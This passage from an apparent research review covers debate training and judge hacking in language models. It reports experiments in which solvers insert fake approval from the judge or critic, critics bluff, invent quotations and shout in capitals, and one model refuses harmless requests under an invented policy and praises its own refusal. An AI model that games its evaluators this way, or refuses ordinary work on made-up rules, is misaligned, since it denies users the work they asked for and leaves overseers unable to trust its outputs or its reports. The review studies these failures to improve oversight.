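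The closest parallel in debate is the penalty that Kenton and colleagues applied to critics who exceeded a word limit. Critics with fewer words have less room for qualifications and explanation. To check for substitution, researchers could compare critics trained with and without the limit, measuring how certain their objections sound and how often those objections are right.

Corrections to judges need the same kind of test. Yin and colleagues measured the effects of warnings and self-debiasing on fixed pairs of answers, but did not optimize debaters against the corrected judges. A judge warned about citations might do well on those pairs and still reward debaters for adding precise figures or technical terms. To check for this, researchers could have debaters write several speeches on questions with known answers and submit the one the warned judge rates highest. They could then repeat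 the process with an unwarned judge and compare the speeches and the accuracy of the verdicts.

They would also need to repeat the test for each new debater. Some debaters' longer speeches may also be their more careful ones, while others' may not, so the same warning could improve one debater's arguments and make another's worse.

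## What models trained to convince a judge learned to do

Several research groups have trained models on a judge's verdicts and then studied what the models wrote. Their experiments show that models learn the habits the judge rewards and use them more often, even when their answers are wrong. This supports the claim that debaters adapt to their judge, but whether debaters facing a judge who distrusts rhetoric will learn to sound modest or brief remains untested.

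### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training it was better at mathematics than the judge.

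The researchers compared three sources of reward. In the first, the judge saw only the solution from Alice, the solver. In the second, it also saw the objections from Bob, the critic. In the third, a program compared Alice's answer with the known correct answer, which gave a rough ceiling for the other two.

On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the solver trained alone, 74.7% for the solver trained by debate and 77.3% for the solver trained on true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training alone on the judge's reward and training on true answers. The gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate peaks higher than training alone at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

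The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell even as her reward kept rising, but with one it stayed near its peak. The researchers tracked the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance. It fell steadily in the single-player runs but held up for much longer under debate. This stability matters on tasks without known answers, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

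### What the solver learned without an opponent

The solver trained alone learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare some problems flawed. It also inserted comments approving its solution while posing as the judge or Bob. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

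In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so she counted only the ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain and got 2⁷, or 128.

The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every set of remaining letters gives 704. Alice gave a wrong count, made up approval from Bob and the judge, and declared that she was confident and right. The real judge repeated her steps and accepted the answer.

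The judge's prompt in these runs already included the instruction to ignore persuasive language, but Alice's tactics still worked. Kenton and colleagues report no run without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat or not at all.

### Why a trick spreads more easily than a method

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a fifth of the problems, and the results suggest why models pick up such habits so readily. The solver rewarded for true answers got much more reward on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was far smaller for the solver rewarded by the judge.

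They conclude that skill at convincing a judge generalizes more easily than skill at solving mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, presentation cues should spread across questions especially easily, since a debater can add a confident tone to any argument. A debater could then also learn to use a style everywhere from a few questions on which it won undeservedly.

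### The critic and the word limit

Adding a critic, Bob, removed most of the solver's tricks, though Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. But Bob developed his own tricks. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit, where Bob's long criticisms won almost every debate. They blame the judge's preference for length. They also note that the structure of the debate favors Bob, because he can tailor his attack after reading Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any attack.

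All three limits, from 50 to 150 words, made training stable and led to similar peak accuracy. The limits applied only to what the judge could read, not to Bob's private reasoning. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. He had learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. He had also learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording of the problem, which occasionally won some votes but seldom a majority.

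At 150 words, Bob also learned to use bold text and emphatic language, and he sometimes dominated the debates, although Alice's accuracy held steady. The researchers describe critiques in which Bob used capital letters to demand that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", and they regard these as apparent attempts to exploit the judge.

The researchers describe more emphasis under the loosest length limit than under the tightest. This is evidence against the idea that the models used emphasis as a substitute for length, but it is weak because the researchers read transcripts and did not publish counts of bold or capitalized words at each limit.

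A short critique can be enough when an error is in one place. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice minimized an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob replied in a few sentences that it could not, and the judge checked the point and ruled against her. An error that depends on several steps of a long proof is harder to explain in 100 words. This puts critics with sound objections at a disadvantage, because a bluff needs no supporting steps.

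The standard judge did not accept every bluff. When Alice correctly solved a logarithm problem, Bob claimed she had contradicted herself over a special case. The judge rechecked the algebra, found the objection mistaken and ruled for Alice.

### What the judge knew about the debaters

Besides the line about persuasive language, the judge's prompt in the debates included an instruction to assess Bob's critique critically, since he had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. In debates where Alice could reply, the prompt also included a similar warning about her and an instruction to ignore who had spoken last. It did not mention bold text, capitals, confidence or length.

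In most runs, the warning about Bob was inaccurate at first, but training made it accurate. His default prompt cast him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. An alternative prompt asked for the strongest evidence against Alice and told him not to concede. With either prompt, training made Bob the same adversarial, nitpicking critic, because he got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer.

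Reward also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the researchers told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer, she did so at first, but late in training she was solving the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. If these results carry over to style and the judge rewards doubt in general, asking debaters to express doubt only when they are unsure would have little lasting effect.

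### A weaker judge and more rhetoric

Kenton and colleagues removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, to see what happens when a judge has to rely on the debaters. Bob then bluffed routinely. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and added bold text and capitals. The judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she also used capitals and accusations.

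Yet the verdicts were more accurate with Alice's reply than without it. Her solutions also improved, to nearly the accuracy she reached with the standard judge and a single critique. More forceful debates can therefore accompany better answers, as long as they still expose enough real errors. With the standard judge, the extra reply brought no benefit.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic, Bob, because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This is reasonable if the aim is to train a good solver. It would not reassure someone who planned to read the debates and decide what to believe, since that reader would see Bob's invented quotations.

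### A critic rewarded for the truth

Another experiment tested whether Bob could do better with incentives to be honest. The researchers kept Alice's model fixed and used the known answers to reward Bob in one of two ways. In one version, he only had to judge correctly whether her solution was right. In the other, he had to get the judge to reach the correct verdict, by supporting Alice when she was right and refuting her when she was wrong.

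Bob became good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck to its first assessment. They did not test either explanation.

Stubbornness in the judge would be a form of the general distrust that warnings can produce. If the judge had its usual prompt in this experiment, it was told to treat Bob as someone who attacks correct solutions, which would give it a reason to discount his honest objections. Rerunning the experiment without that instruction would show whether the warning slowed Bob down.

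### Critics that made judges reject correct answers

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters at about the same time and found that the critic did more damage. Their debaters came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and their weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the longer version of the game, the solver proposed an answer, the critic attacked it, the solver replied and the critic spoke last.

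The solver's accuracy rose throughout training, but after the first 50 steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive terms, repeatedly calling it incomplete or inadequate. A stronger judge showed the same trend more gradually.

The judge increasingly rejects correct arguments because it is swayed by the critic's rhetoric. A developer who saw only the rising rejections might mistake this for overcorrection and loosen the judge's standards for solutions, instead of fixing how it treats the critic's attacks on them.

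The critic also learned to call the proposal correct in its first speech and incorrect in its last. Early agreement gives the solver nothing to rebut, and the solver has no turn left when the attack comes. This timing advantage is a simpler explanation than a feigned concession, which the behaviour resembles. Nothing in the experiment shows that the judge trusted the critic more for having agreed at first. Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour mainly to its having the last word and gaining nothing from honesty.

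The solver could keep improving against such a biased judge because training compares several attempts at the same question. If the judge accepts 20% of correct proposals and 5% of incorrect ones, it rejects most proposals, but the correct ones still score above the group's average.

These results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues present them as an illustration. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

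### Whether the critic has to learn

Researchers disagree about how much of debate's benefit comes from training the critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a solver write up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions and submit the one its judge preferred. Without a critic, the solver won more often but became less accurate as it wrote more candidate answers. Adding a critic removed this effect, but also selecting the critic's best arguments brought no statistically significant gain.

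Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and concluded that the two sides have to train together. Runs that allowed the judge to declare a draw also did no better than the single-player version. The experiments differ in task, models and form of optimization, and ten questions are too few to settle whether an untrained critic is enough. If it is, developers could avoid much of the learned rhetoric by not rewarding critics at all.

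Debate training can improve verdicts too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions and had them argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy rose, whereas earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant increase.

### Errors that become more convincing

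Models can also learn to persuade through content. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One model writes answers, judges them without seeing the correct answer, and trains on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low.

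Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, so the judge's reward caused it to widen. Judges that were not used in the training also accepted the new errors.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
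|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| First three judges, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

*Share of the model's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of three training runs, from Zhou.*

The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy and shorter on average than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Zhou concludes that the model was exploiting plausible content rather than surface style. A second model, Gemma-3-12B, showed the same inflation in three of its five runs, but in those runs its answers grew longer. A rule against long answers would therefore have caught Gemma's errors but favoured the first model's.

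When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate's solution throughout. Zhou infers that the shown solution had been anchoring the judge. The remedy depends on a judge that can solve the problem. On coding tasks, it made the smallest judge slightly easier to exploit, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong.

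Zhou's formula for the gap explains when this problem is worst:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × share of those accepted) − (share of answers that are right × share of those rejected)

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the same model could reason normally, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points. Debate is meant for difficult questions, where more answers are wrong, so the gap can be larger.

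### How a judge's ability affects exploitation

Models trained against a better judge still learn to fool it, but to a lesser extent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on GSM8K in 12 pairings with judges of different sizes. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less severely (rank correlation −0.69). When the smaller model trained against a one-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, and the judge ended up accepting everything the model wrote. Against a seven-billion-parameter judge, the model's accuracy stayed at 33% and the judge's acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%.

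It is harder to explain why some judges were fooled sooner than others. Wang compared two pairings of a judge with a model in training and found that the judge with the larger advantage in ability was fooled 3.5 times sooner, contrary to the theory that a larger advantage delays exploitation. But the experiment's 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the gap in ability from that of the judge's own ability. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the debaters.

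The errors that convinced the judge were again fluent and ordinary. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the seven-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A judge that completely ignored tone, length and formatting could still accept this answer, because the only way to catch the error is to add the numbers.

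### Rules against tricks already seen

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence of models adapting to a corrected judge. The researchers trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges. In preliminary tests, those models had produced text designed to manipulate the score, so the researchers added a rule and other safeguards to the judges' prompt before the main experiment.

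Models trained against judges that scored immediately did well with their own judge but increasingly badly with gpt-oss-120b. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the models trained against them scored well with both. One of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, found a new way to manipulate both judges. It refused harmless requests, invented a policy that prohibited them and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. Even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to target this pattern, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

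The tactic also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. The small model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of the 85.2% listed for Gemini 2.5. The tactic had emerged late in training. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so the short training run that Lamparth and colleagues recommend for testing a correction could have missed the tactic.

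The model may have been copying a style that its judge trusted, since a refusal that cites a policy looks responsible and the judges' prompt asked them to value harmlessness. But the outputs also contained text meant to confuse the judge about where the answer ended, and the researchers did not isolate which part worked. Their safeguards targeted this kind of manipulation, not confidence or eloquence.

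### No direct test of imitation

A limited search of preprints posted since December 2025 found no experiment that trains debaters against a judge trained specifically to resist rhetoric and measures whether the debaters imitate the style the judge favors. Yin et al. and Zhou et al. tested their corrected judges on prepared answers.

The DeepMind experiment comes closest to testing how debaters adapt to a judge that distrusts rhetoric, because its judge had an instruction to ignore persuasive language and its debaters trained against that judge for many steps. The debaters became more emphatic, using more bold text and capitals. If the instruction had made the judge count emphasis against a speaker, training should have made these cues rarer. Their spread suggests that the judge had not overcorrected on them, and that it still rewarded them or at least did not penalize them much. A single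 general instruction may be too weak to make a judge distrustful enough to reward modesty.

The experiment also leaves open whether emphasis became a worse guide to the truth, because Kenton and colleagues do not report separately how often Bob used it against correct and incorrect solutions.

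## How to correct a judge without rewarding a new style

A sterner warning to the judge might have stopped the DeepMind debaters from using bold text and capitals, but it might also have taught them to sound modest. A good correction preserves what a cue reveals about the truth and leaves debaters little to gain from faking a different style. Telling a judge to favour hedged answers does neither, because it discards any evidence that a confident tone provides and rewards every debater for writing "probably".

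### A smaller weight on the cue

A judge can keep using a cue but rely on it less. The model by Frankel and Kartik shows how much less. As before, w is the weight that the judge gives the cue and m is how easy the cue is to manipulate. The judge wants to estimate the speaker's natural level of the cue, which in a debate has to stand in for the strength of the argument. If natural level and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the judge's average squared error is

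error = (1 − w)² + m²w⁴

The first term is the real difference between speakers that the judge fails to use. The second is the exaggeration speakers add in response to the weight the judge applies.

| Weight on the cue | What the judge does | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.59 | Counts the cue against the speaker | 2.65 |
| 0 | Ignores the cue | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Uses the best possible weight | 0.29 |
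| 0.68 | Uses the weight that matches the data it produces | 0.32 |
| 1 | Uses the weight measured before anyone exaggerates | 1.00 |

*Calculated from the model by Frankel and Kartik, with m = 1.*

A developer who measured the cue before training would choose a weight of 1. Debaters would then exaggerate so much that the judge might as well ignore the cue. Measuring again on the new speeches would give a lower weight. If the judge used a weight of 0.68, debaters' speeches in response would also produce a measured weight of 0.68.

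Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower than this but still positive. At 0.68, the judge is already making the best use of the speeches it sees, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. But it immediately reduces exaggeration, which makes the cue more informative. The developer then has to avoid raising the weight again, even though speeches written for a judge with a weight of 0.59 would seem to justify 0.74.

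The result assumes that the judge's estimate rises linearly with the cue, that speakers know the cue's weight and differ in their ability to game it, and that the judge cares only about accuracy. Frankel and Kartik note that a larger weight can be better if the judge also wants to encourage the behaviour itself. A developer who wants debaters to show their reasoning could therefore heavily discount a confident tone while still rewarding explanation.

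Even the best weight leaves some error, and nobody knows how to set a language model's weight on tone to 0.59. A written warning is too imprecise, and adjusting a reward model's internal activations takes trial and error on questions with known answers. The model behind that figure is more useful as a guide to direction, which is to reduce the judge's reliance on a cue, especially where the cue is easy to fake, and to stop before the preference reverses.

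### A price for feigned doubt

Developers can also replace words such as "probably" with a stated probability and score it against the truth. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A debater who is 90% sure and says so expects a score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the same debater says 60%, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18. For a true confidence of p and a stated confidence of q,

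expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The debater can't avoid the first part of the expected Brier score. The second part penalizes feigned doubt as much as feigned certainty. On its own, the Brier score therefore preserves the information in a debater's confidence and doesn't reward faking it.

However, the Brier score barely penalizes small misstatements. Saying 80% instead of 90% adds only 0.01 to the score. Suppose a win is worth one point and the judge prefers modesty, so that a debater's chance of winning rises by three percentage points for every ten percentage points of confidence it gives up. The debater then does best by understating its confidence by 15 percentage points. Doubling the weight on the Brier score halves this to 7.5, but the debater still gains by feigning some doubt as long as the judge rewards it.

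The score also requires someone to know the answer, but debate is meant for questions where nobody does. Developers could mix in questions with known answers and score only those, but debaters might learn to recognize them.

Assigning sides creates a more basic conflict between reporting honest probabilities and winning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a debater's reward was the judge's expected confidence in the side it had to defend. A debater that is 90% sure its assigned answer is wrong would get the best Brier score by giving that answer a 10% chance, but this would concede the debate. If both debaters reported their probabilities honestly, the judge could rely on those and ignore the arguments.

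Probability scores fit better in a format where the critic chooses its own position. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer, and both debaters could win. In that format, a critic could state an honest probability without abandoning an assigned side. It would still need to persuade the judge, and the critic rewarded for the truth in the DeepMind experiment was slow to learn how.

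### Claims the judge can check

Discounting tone and scoring confidence both treat style as evidence about a claim. A judge that can check the claim itself needs that evidence less. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. Models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

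Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could only quote, because arguments helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. The researchers kept arguments in their main experiments because they make debates more natural to read.

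Debaters can adapt to a check like this in ways that help the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training nearly doubled the number of quoted words in debaters' speeches, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The debaters were still learning what persuaded the judge, but their quotations gave it information about a story it could not read.

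A genuine quotation can mislead when it is taken out of context, and some correct answers have no sentence that proves them. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% the text only implied it. A judge that demanded a quotation for everything would overcorrect and penalize answers that require inference. Marking which quotations are verified doesn't always help either, because AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones despite their instructions.

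A program can't check most claims in this way, so the judge has to check them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see how often judges worked through the problem themselves. Where debate helped, judges did so in 91% to 100% of the reviewed debates. Where debate didn't help, adding a critic lowered that rate from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

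*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of a useful check. A program had to build a tree with n nodes and a requested sum of subtree sizes. The program tested only whether the requested sum was below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a sum of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

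In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, listed a special case for 0 that the code did not contain, and dismissed the objection. A developer who looked only for signs of careful checking would have approved this verdict too.

Checking takes more computation than reading, but it doesn't require a long debate. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message gave almost all the benefit at the time of judging, so developers could skip the rebuttals. Removing citations and other presentational features before the comparison, as TRACE does, can complement checking but doesn't establish whether a claim is true.

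### When checking backfires

Telling a judge to verify everything can cause overcorrection. In their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues told judges to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. They then removed these instructions and had the judges decide again.

| Judge | Proposer's defence only: with → without instructions | Debate with a critic: with → without instructions |
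|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 → 0.774 | 0.833 → 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 → 0.820 | 0.837 → 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 → 0.753 | 0.787 → 0.732 |

*Macro-F1 on programming problems, from Elasky and colleagues. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.*

The instructions harmed Qwen3.5-35B most when it had no critic. Elasky and colleagues report that they made it reject many more correct answers, without a matching fall in the wrong answers it accepted. In a sample of debates where this judge had overruled both debaters, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. A judge that can't check answers reliably may therefore reject correct ones when told to verify them.

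The larger Qwen judge hardly changed, and gpt-oss-20B did worse without the instructions. Formatting may explain part of that decline, since it also produced more unreadable verdicts. Developers therefore have to test a verification prompt on the judge that will use it.

Accurate checks can also mislead a judge that can make only a few. Suppose the judge in the lease dispute can ask one yes-or-no question about the documents. The debater on the false side mentions that the tenant's letter included a forwarding address. The judge checks this, finds that it is true and gives that debater more credit, although the address has nothing to do with the deadline.

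A badly worded question can also hurt the true side. If the judge asks whether the documents show that the landlord received the letter on 3 July without complaint, a strict checker might answer no because the documents don't mention complaints. The judge might then doubt the date, even though it is correct. A judge with no questions would have had to compare the arguments as a whole, and a judge with enough questions could have confirmed the dates and counted the days.

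More rounds of checking help only if each round has a real chance of exposing the error. *Trust but Verify (2026)* gives the standard guarantee that if a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. At q = 0.5, five rounds reduce the claim's chance of surviving to about 3%. But if the judge cannot recognize the error, q is 1 and extra rounds do not help. According to the paper, the conditions for such a guarantee do not automatically hold for a fixed language model.

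*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate (2026)* analyses learning from debate mathematically and finds that an unreliable verifier can reduce accuracy disproportionately. A check that makes occasional mistakes may therefore be good enough for reading a single debate but too unreliable when the verdicts are used for training.

### Retraining the judge on adapted debaters

A fixed judge gives debaters a fixed target. Developers can instead retrain the judge on debaters that have learned to exploit it:

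1. Train debaters against the current judge on questions with known answers.
2. Collect equal numbers of persuasive speeches for correct and wrong answers.
3. Train the judge to tell them apart, keeping some speeches from earlier rounds.
4. Optimize new debaters against the retrained judge, test its verdicts on them and repeat.

The balance in the second step keeps the judge from learning to treat persuasion as a sign of error. Developers should also check how often each cue appears with correct and wrong answers. If confident speeches are equally common for both, the judge can't use confidence to tell them apart. That keeps it from learning to prefer less confident speeches, but it also discards any useful information in the cue. A partial balance would keep some of that information, in line with the small positive weight that Frankel and Kartik recommend.

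Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested a related procedure on school mathematics. One model solved the problems, and a second model rewrote the solutions in one of two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In the sneaky role, it saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. After each round, it was retrained on examples from all rounds so far.

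The sneaky model needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that retraining made the verifier harder to exploit. Separating solving from explaining also preserved accuracy, which was 57.0% for the solver alone and 56.9% after faithful rewriting, compared with 22.3% for a model that had to learn both tasks together.

The faithful model's solutions also became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check, so this may be a real improvement or another style that the verifier scored highly. The method also needs questions with known answers, because the sneaky model is given the correct answer.

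Retraining has helped reward models too. *Cooper (2025)* updates a reward model alongside the model that trains on it. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the training reward rose nearly to its maximum. With updates, accuracy kept improving and ended at about 58%, so the main benefit was preventing a collapse.

Developers can also harden a reward model before using it to train other models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models (2026)* did this with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause scoring errors. Models trained with the hardened reward model changed less from their starting behaviour, and a language model judge preferred their answers. These results are consistent with less exploitation of the reward model, but the judge could share some of its weaknesses.

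None of these experiments trained opposing debaters against a judge that learned between rounds.

### Whether retraining settles

Each new judge changes what debaters gain from a style, so the process could settle or go round in circles. The model by Frankel and Kartik can produce either outcome. If debaters adapt fully to a weight of w, measuring the cue again gives a new weight of

1 / (1 + m²w²)

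With m = 1, a judge whose weight on the cue starts at 1 moves to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. If the cue is three times as easy to manipulate, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. When the judge relies on the cue, debaters exaggerate it, so the judge nearly stops using it. Debaters then stop exaggerating, the cue looks reliable again, and the judge goes back to using it.

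Smaller updates can stop this cycle. If the judge moves only halfway to each new estimate, its weight settles at about 0.40. Keeping speeches from earlier rounds, as Kim and Lee did, may have a similar effect because no single round then determines what the judge learns.

Kim and Lee also prove that if the verifier in their game commits to its strategy first, then at equilibrium it accepts every correct solution from the faithful model and rejects every wrong solution. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is possible, which is a lot to assume for a judge weaker than its debaters. The proof does not show that training will reach the equilibrium, and two rounds are too few to tell whether the process settles.

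Training can also be disrupted if the judge improves much faster than the debaters. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction (2025)* trained a music model alongside a second model that learned to distinguish its output from real music. If the second model improves too quickly, the music model gets no useful signal, so the researchers paused the second model's updates until the music model caught up. A debate judge that learned to reject every speech would cause the same problem, because every speech would earn the same reward.

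*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, warns that a model and its evaluator may converge on a new form of exploitation that is harder to see. It also concludes that outside human preference data remains necessary, because signals a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. For debate, human preferences alone may not be enough, since people can share the judge's bias toward a style. Developers would need new questions with trustworthy answers in each round, and would still have to assume that what the judge learned carries over to questions nobody can yet answer.
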